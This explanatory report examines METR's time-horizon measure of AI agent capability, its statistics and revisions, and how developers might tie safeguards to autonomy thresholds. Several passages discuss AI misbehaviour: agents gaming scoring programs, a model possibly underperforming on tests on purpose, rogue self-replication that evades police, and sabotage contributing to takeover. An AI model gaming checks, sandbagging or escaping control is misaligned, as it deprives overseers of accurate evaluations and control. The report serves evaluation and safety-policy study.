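# Using the Trend in AI Task Length to Warn of Autonomy Thresholds

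## What a time horizon is and how it could serve as a warning

A time horizon measures how much an AI system can do on its own by how long skilled people need to do the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. The paper reported that the longest horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many AI developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capabilities, and growth this regular might give a developer or a regulator advance notice of when that will happen. How useful the notice would be depends on a few choices, some of which change the predicted date by years.

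### One task and its score

One of METR's tasks is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from example files in both formats. A skilled person needs 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also list much shorter and much longer tasks. People take three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, and eight hours to write graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

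An AI model on its own only produces text. To attempt the conversion job, it needs a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes the result of each action back to it, so it can run its script, read the error and try again. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person guiding it.

METR runs an agent several times on each of more than a hundred tasks and compares its success rate with the time people took. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to that decline. The task length at which the curve passes through 50% is the agent's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is several times shorter. METR predicts that an agent with a 50% horizon of 56 minutes has an even chance of completing a task as long as the conversion job.

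A model that averages a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may not have an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore describes performance across a collection of tasks, and is a weak guide to whether a model can do a particular job of that length, including one that people are worried about.

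A time horizon measures how long tasks take people. The most common misreading is that it measures how long a model can work alone. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and having less to look up. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

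METR measures task length by how long it takes professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who are new to the task. It compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can take over a day and a half of an experienced employee's work.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the public announcement of the measure, explains why it grades agents by task length rather than by subject or another kind of difficulty. Agents often seem to have the skills for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. Length also provides a common scale. Models soon reach the top of ordinary tests, and a score on an old test cannot be compared with a score on its replacement. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has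 one of 110 minutes, and one can draw a line between them. The doubling time is how long the best available horizon takes to double along that line.

### From Ngo's idea to the update of November 2026

In 2023 the researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading AI by the length of human work it can match. Kwa and colleagues credit him with the idea and note similar ones in the work of Carlsmith and Cotra. METR's contribution in March 2025 was to time people on 170 tasks, run models released since 2019 on the same tasks, and plot the results against the models' release dates. That first suite of tasks is called TH1.

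According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher time-horizon scores, and investors study the chart for signs of where the industry is going. This makes it awkward to use the measure as a warning. Developers can now advertise a long horizon, but under a rule that ties safeguards to it, the same result would cost them money and perhaps delay a release.

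In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, TH1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones. Models soon became too capable for the new suite as well, and in May METR added a notice to its chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Progress still looked exponential on tasks where a program can check the answer, but models did worse than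 people on work that called for judgement. In one exercise, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

### Promises that wait for a capability

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated safety step if a model shows a stated capability. The step might be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), closer monitoring of the model, or a delay in releasing it. Such commitments appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become, because they need only agree on what to do if the capability appears, and a developer whose models never show it never has to take the step. Kwa and colleagues observe that many frontier developers have made commitments of this kind based on measures of specific capabilities.

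An autonomy threshold is a capability threshold defined by how independently a model can act. Developers and evaluators usually have one of three abilities in mind. A model that could do AI research might speed up the development of its successors until safeguards fell behind. A model that could acquire resources and copy itself might get money or computing power, install itself on machines its developer doesn't control, and keep running there. A model that could carry out cyberattacks would let unskilled people, or an agent acting without being told to, break into systems that now take an expert to breach. Each of these takes many steps that depend on one another, so the length of task an agent can complete seems relevant.

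The connection is already fairly direct for AI research, because developers have begun to sort their own research tasks by how long they take people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

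A developer can also cross a threshold before anyone outside notices. Also in November 2026, METR published a partly redacted investigation of Anthropic, based on privileged access to the company. It found that AI capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their rate of 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". This was one researcher's reading, and it came after the fact and required months of inside access. Security and monitoring take time to build, so a developer needs warning well before a model reaches a threshold. Testing the newest model cannot give that warning, but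 a trend might.

### The argument in four steps

The case for using the trend as a warning goes like this:

1. Measure the time horizon of the best agents available now.
2. Fit a trend to the horizons of successive models, which gives the doubling time.
3. Name the trigger horizon, the task length that stands for the autonomy threshold.
4. Read off the crossing date, at which the trend reaches the trigger horizon.

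Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the trigger horizon is one working month, or 167 hours, the gap is a little under four doublings. At seven months per doubling, the trend would cross the trigger in spring 2028, so a developer whose safeguards take a year to build should begin in spring 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made a similar projection for the same one-month mark and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

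*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers by foxphilip, advises readers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. The arithmetic mostly supports this. If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the crossing date moves by only one doubling time, whereas an error in the doubling time stretches or shrinks the entire wait. The explainer puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, which gives the example a crossing date in March 2027, before the developer on the slower trend would have started work.

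Each step can fail in its own way. Measurement fails when the tests don't have enough hard tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate also depends on the success rate required and on whose completion times are used. On a small set of METR's own coding problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor a day could take a maintainer about an hour.

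The trend depends on which years one fits. In January 2026, Cotra used the long-run doubling time, with some allowance for a faster recent one, to forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached roughly 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, so she had changed her mind based on an uncertain measurement.

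Choosing the trigger horizon is the step with the least data behind it, because horizons are measured on tidy test tasks and the danger comes from messier real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic rameznaam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research work to estimate the 80% horizon on that work. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusted the figure in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes for Google. The horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If he is right, a trigger horizon that ignores this difference would set off the alarm about five doublings early, or nearly three years at seven months per doubling.

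The date read off in the last step depends on whose models the trend tracks. METR's trend follows the best publicly announced model, plotted at its announcement date, and a given developer may be ahead of the trend or behind it. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. The public date may be the right one for cyberattacks by outsiders. But a company can use a model for its own AI research as soon as the model exists, so for AI research, a crossing date drawn from public models is late by however long the developer keeps its best model to itself.

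## Choosing the task length that should trigger a commitment

Developers usually describe an autonomy threshold as a job a model could take over or an effect it could have, without giving a task length. Someone therefore has to choose a task length as the trigger horizon, and the choices so far range from one working day to three working years.

### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a set of if-then commitments, and two of its thresholds concern AI research. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic must then protect the model's weights from thieves who lack a state's resources, and make a written case that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it can "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective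 scaling". Anthropic must then protect the weights from states as well.

Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used to train the best model, with better methods counted as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that it averaged about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, the product of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. "Dramatic acceleration" means two years of progress at that rate in one year, or roughly thousandfold growth.

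Anthropic kept its threshold of two years of progress in one when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Readers could take the new wording to mean that researchers would get twice as much done, so in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall pace at which AI capabilities improve. That is a much higher bar. On the 2025 estimates, if computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year, better methods would have to supply a nearly 300-fold gain in a year instead of the usual 8.4-fold, which is more than two and a half times their normal pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

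A time horizon doesn't measure how fast a company's AI research is moving. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR had to rely on internal data and staff interviews for its November investigation of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. A time horizon is only a proxy for the cause of the speed-up, which is agents doing enough of the research to produce it.

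Anthropic used task length to define a checkpoint below its two research thresholds, but not to define the thresholds themselves. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considered that a model short of this checkpoint could not have crossed either threshold. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to have the stronger security in place or nearly so, publish an update, and begin testing for the thresholds.

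Anthropic's checkpoint began as a threshold for stronger safeguards. Its first policy, of September 2023, required those safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help, and the benchmark was already "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024 it had decided that models with these abilities would not need the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Anthropic is the only developer known to have tied safeguards to a task length, and it found that the length it had set was too short.

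OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks "AI Self-improvement capabilities" that could make AI systems harder for people to control. Its threshold includes the phrase "superhuman research-scientist". Models already outperform people in narrow ways, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing those narrow abilities from the capability that concerns it. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in which no outside body evaluated GPT-5.5. A task length would be a crude criterion, but outsiders could check it.

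### METR's 20 hours

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to work out how many hours of task length would correspond to two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication, in which a model gets its own resources and keeps itself running. The model's horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR judged that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months if the trend held, and that even 20 hours was too short for either danger.

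The time people spend checking an agent's code makes a tenfold speed-up hard to reach. METR estimates that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding the code takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken. The work could not go ten times as fast even if the agent wrote the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would require agents so reliable that people hardly looked at their output, and METR did not expect that of agents that fail half of all 20-hour tasks.

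This arithmetic is much weaker evidence against smaller speed-ups. If checking an agent's work takes a quarter of the time that coding takes without the agent, the agent can still make coding up to four times as fast. A horizon that rules out METR's tenfold speed-up may therefore not rule out the acceleration in Anthropic's threshold.

METR's argument about rogue replication is looser. An agent trying to keep itself running would face opponents such as police and fraud investigators, and METR expects this to require more complex operations and far more reliability than its test tasks do. METR did not give a corresponding task length in hours.

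To show what 20 hours means, METR listed projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer longer than that, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, or writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. It tested the model and an earlier version on the stargazing program and a text-based adventure game, and all ten attempts failed.

METR placed the danger somewhere above 20 hours but did not say how far above. Its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 had looked less far ahead, finding that further "incremental" development was unlikely to bring either danger. It defined incremental as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, which was a rise of about a quarter in time horizon. METR later saw that this was circular, because it assumed the size of the improvement it was supposed to predict, and used a fixed period of six months in the November report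 instead. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had already warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

### The case for one month

Kwa and colleagues used a longer threshold, one month of work (167 hours), for two reasons. The first comes from Ngo, who described a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working time for the task. He argued that such a system would have to be better than people at writing large software applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees finish settling in and start to be useful after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might learn its way around a workplace as an employee does, and then do the tasks that depend on that knowledge.

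Neither reason firmly supports choosing 167 hours. Ngo describes a system that beats most experts at month-long work in general, but a model with a 50% horizon of one month fails about half of the month-long tasks it is given. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only software and research tasks, but say that AI's abilities in different areas have tended to rise together.

The argument from new employees gives a wide range of task lengths. Kwa and colleagues cite a source that puts the settling-in period at a few weeks to more than a year, and they add that employees often become useful about halfway through. Half of four weeks is 80 working hours, and half of a year is about 1,000. These lengths are 3.6 doublings apart, or about two years at seven months per doubling.

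They conclude only that they "cannot rule out" that a system capable of one-month tasks, even at 50% reliability, could transform society and perhaps do catastrophic harm. On that wording, 167 hours is the point where they can no longer offer reassurance, but they do not claim that danger begins there.

The AI Futures forecasters set a much higher mark for an automated coder, an AI that could take over the programming in AI research. In April 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut the horizon he required from three years to one. The lower figure, about 2,000 working hours, is still twelve times the one-month mark. The trend would reach it 1.6 doublings sooner than the higher figure, or 11 months sooner at the slower pace. METR's tests at the time could not measure much beyond 16 hours, so they could not show which figure was more accurate.

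The table counts doublings from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Horizon | Who uses it | What it stands for | Doublings from 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 hours | Anthropic, 2025 policy | A model below this has not crossed either research threshold | Already passed |
| 20 hours | METR, November 2025 | Too short for a tenfold research speed-up or rogue replication | 0.7 |
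| 167 hours | Kwa and colleagues | Catastrophic harm becomes hard to exclude | 3.8 |
| About 2,000 hours | Kokotajlo, from April 2026 | An automated coder | 7.4 |
| About 6,000 hours | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | An automated coder | 9.0 |

Task length takes almost four years to grow from 20 hours to 2,000 if it doubles every seven months, and almost two if it doubles every three and a half. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how capable a model must be to be dangerous. But the figures also differ because Anthropic and METR were looking for a length below which a model is safe, while Kokotajlo was looking for the length at which a model can do a particular job.

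### Why a short horizon is better evidence than a long one

A short time horizon can support the claim that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. Replicating across the internet or running a research programme requires planning, recovery from mistakes and memory of earlier steps. Test tasks require the same abilities under easier conditions, with clear instructions, a program that checks the answer and usually nobody working against the agent. An agent that fails most day-long test tasks is therefore unlikely to manage weeks of work against people trying to stop it.

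METR treats test results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in the real world. It has seen agents solve many hour-long coding problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

A short task horizon is good evidence that an agent could not operate autonomously in the real world. A long horizon is weaker evidence that it could, because the real world is messier than the tests. An agent with a one-month horizon has shown that it can often finish long, tidy tasks, but it might still fail to get past a bank's fraud department.

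Anthropic has run into the same problem with biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the results no longer support a strong argument that a model's risk is low. They do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic (2026) calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

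In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI-research threshold, AI R&D-4, but reported that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's 12-hour estimate for the model was already past the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, so the simplest argument for ruling out the threshold probably no longer worked. Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

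Inside the zone, the response depends on the burden of proof. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. A developer with that rule should set the trigger horizon at the point where it can no longer show this, which comes well before the model is likely to have the ability. Safeguards will then start early and may be unnecessary, and Anthropic expected that it might have to maintain them for a substantial period. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a finding of this kind, that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. It had rated its earlier models one level lower.

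Evidence that leads a developer to take precautions may not persuade others to act. Anthropic took precautions when it was unsure whether they were needed, but it found that its uncertainty did little to persuade other companies and governments to act. A regulator could use a horizon of 20 hours if it can require developers to show that a model is safe, but even a horizon of 167 hours would be little help to a regulator that must first prove danger.

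### When a short horizon gives false comfort

Ruling out a dangerous capability because a model's time horizon is too short assumes that the work includes a long task that can't be split up. If an attack consists of thousands of short jobs, many agents with a two-hour horizon may be able to carry it out together. An agent inside an AI company could also do damage by tampering with work it already has access to. METR accepts that such sabotage might contribute to an AI takeover without a tenfold speed-up or rogue replication. It largely left sabotage out of the November report because it found it hard to decide which kinds to cover.

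The test can also understate a model's ability, depending on the scaffold and techniques the evaluator uses. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours and 42 minutes with its own scaffold. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a roughly comparable set of tasks, the estimate was under an hour. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests under its first policy had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

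A model might deliberately do badly on a test. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise when METR was testing it. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, though it called this evidence weak. It also relied, without independent verification, on OpenAI's statement that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

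The task suite must also contain enough long tasks for a model to fail. To see how far its suite could measure, METR gave an imaginary agent the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. The imaginary agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 and a half without tasks that looked faulty, and METR considered both figures too high. METR's 20-hour mark was beyond that range, so it depended on projection and on judgement about a few longer projects. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists extending the time-horizon measure among its major projects.

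Even a sound result applies only to the model tested, and a better model may follow within months. Anthropic's first policy therefore required a sixfold buffer in scale between tested models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because testing science was not mature enough for it to know how large the buffer should be. If scale grows 35-fold a year, a sixfold buffer covers about six months of progress. A developer that wanted six months' notice of a 167-hour horizon would need to act when the horizon reached about 92 hours if horizons double every seven months, or about 51 hours if they double every three and a half.

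## Measuring a model's time horizon

A developer that plans to act when a model's time horizon reaches 51 or 92 hours needs someone to measure it. METR's procedure has stayed broadly the same since 2025, but it has changed the tasks and corrected the statistics, and each revision changed the results.

### Tasks, timings and runs

METR begins with a collection of tasks. Each has written instructions, any files the job needs, and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues built the 2025 suite, TH1, from 170 tasks in three sets:

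- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.
- SWAA ("software atomic actions") supplied 66 single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as deciding which team at a company should investigate an alert.

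METR wrote the short SWAA tasks so that it could measure old models. GPT-3, from 2020, failed every HCAST task but got about two thirds of the SWAA tasks right. Without them, METR could not have put GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same scale as later models, and the trend would have started in 2023. The suite has very few tasks that take between 30 seconds and a few minutes, so horizons in that range are less certain.

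Next, METR times people on the tasks. For TH1 it used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours rather than two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

METR then tries out scaffolds and fixes obvious problems on a small, separate set of tasks, so that it doesn't tune the agent to the real test. In 2025 it ran each agent about eight times on each task, and it now launches six runs. Each run continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

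Some agents get a good score without doing the job, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for this, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't measure every notable model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. A regulator who relied on METR's published horizons could miss a model that crossed the trigger.

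Finally, METR turns each score into a success or a failure. Some tasks can only be passed or failed. On an HCAST task with a range of scores, the agent succeeds if it reaches the target METR set for people. On RE-Bench, it succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

Kwa and colleagues counted only passes and failures, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, a horizon of 56 minutes. When they tried giving partial credit, its horizon rose to nearly two hours. They thought partial credit overstated the abilities of recent models, because an agent can average half marks on a task much more easily than it can match a person half the time.

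### The curve and an example

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task. It fits this formula to them, separately for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task.
- t is the task's length, in human working time.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

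When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR knows t and estimates h and β by finding the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely.

In an invented example, an agent attempts five tasks eight times each. With natural logarithms, the fit gives a horizon h of 126 minutes and a slope β of almost exactly 1.

| Time people take | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
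|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 100% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 7 | 88% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 63% | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 38% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% | 12% |

With a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). For the one-hour task, that is 126/(126 + 60), or 68%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 32 minutes for this agent.

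The 126-minute horizon is a point on a curve drawn through results for shorter and longer tasks, so a single success or failure doesn't determine it, and none of the five tasks takes 126 minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, describes the figure in one place as "the longest task that the model can complete". By that description, the invented agent's horizon would be 16 hours, because it succeeded once at the longest task. Further down, the page describes the method correctly.

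METR also adjusts for tasks that resemble each other. One HCAST family asks for crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make the others. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of four therefore counts half as much as a task on its own, and the whole family counts as two tasks.

The logistic curve comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and psychological tests. A test designer normally works out how hard each question is from the answers people give. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. This lets METR express an agent's ability in hours and measure a new agent without recalculating the old ones. But it has to assume that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

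### Errors that models share

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much a model's measured time horizon would vary if METR had collected different data. It draws a random sample of task families with replacement, so some families can appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the runs on each task in the same way, and recalculates the horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

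The bootstrap has to draw whole families of tasks because similar tasks add less information than unrelated ones. Repeated runs on the same task also add little. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome for 83% of agent-task pairs in METR's data, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Running an agent 50 times on each task instead of six would therefore narrow the interval much less than adding new families of tasks.

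METR (2026) put the usual error in time horizon estimates at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but Kwa, who led the original paper, wrote in METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR (2026) recalculated its horizons without the 34 tasks whose text is public, in case models had seen them in training. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing the five RE-Bench tasks caused nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good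 at that kind of problem.

METR is more confident about the trend than about any one model's horizon, because much of the error affects all models in the same way. Tasks that take people an hour can vary widely in difficulty for AI, and models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. If METR happened to choose one-hour tasks that are easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be longer. Even if this doubled every horizon, the line on METR's chart would move up, but its slope and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

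The measured trend is accurate only if measurement error affects weak and strong models equally. If METR's short tasks are unusually hard for AI and its long tasks unusually easy, the measured horizons will be too short for old models and too long for new ones, and the trend will look faster than it is.

### The larger suite of January 2026

The move to TH1.1 gave METR a partial test of this. The new suite has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 66 from SWAA (the same number as before) and five from RE-Bench. METR added 73 tasks, revised 53 of those it kept and removed 15, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of them. Kinniment and colleagues followed with a third suite, TH2, in November.

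The additional long tasks narrowed the intervals for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range had been just under two hours to about 21 hours, and it became just under three hours to about 12. The central estimates moved as well, and the older models moved in the opposite direction from the newer ones:

| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
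| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

With the new task suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is within the old margin of error, but METR points out that this margin allows for an entirely different set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The slope of the trend is still known more precisely than any single model's time horizon, but it can also change with the choice of tasks.

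METR also switched to Inspect, a different software system for running agents, and this had a smaller effect. When it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both systems, three had shorter horizons with Inspect and two had longer ones. METR concluded that most of the changes in horizon between suites came from the tasks and from chance.

METR publishes the result of each run, so anyone can check these calculations. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports 41,629 runs in the TH1 release and 24,008 in the TH1.1 release.

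### The mistake METR fixed in March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. Its program was supposed to find the values of h and β that best matched the results, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β. Penalties like this are used to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty made every curve a little flatter than the data justified.

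Flattening the curve makes the estimated horizon too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so the data constrain its curve at short lengths, where its success rate is well above 50%. A flatter curve from there reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most tasks, so the data constrain its curve where its success rate is well below 50%, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter length.

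The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would delay a crossing date by a little over two months if horizons double every seven months. The mistake had also made growth look slightly faster, because it lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The doubling times that METR published in January 2026 predate the correction.

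METR also found a weakness in how the method handles very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail them, but real agents occasionally do, and fitting those few failures flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

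METR tried other reasonable curves and got 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. It compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the agent's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, which suggests METR doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each. Most alternatives gave recent models shorter horizons than the published ones, though still within the margins of error.

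Formulas other than the logistic one can also work on other kinds of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic formula with one in which success decays exponentially with the time people take. The two formulas ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of results on one benchmark, and these summaries depend on the people timed and the tasks chosen.

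### Why a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is easier than it looks

METR assumes in all its horizon estimates that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Going from a two-minute task to a four-minute one therefore adds as much difficulty as going from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

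Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and required only that difficulty not fall as human time rose. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but these predicted no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a single spline to all the models' results.

The spline was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that took people 25 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took 3 minutes. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is the same number of doublings but requires a much larger improvement.

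The paper doesn't establish why the curve is flat there. Part of the reason may be that short tasks include overhead, which makes them longer but not harder. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

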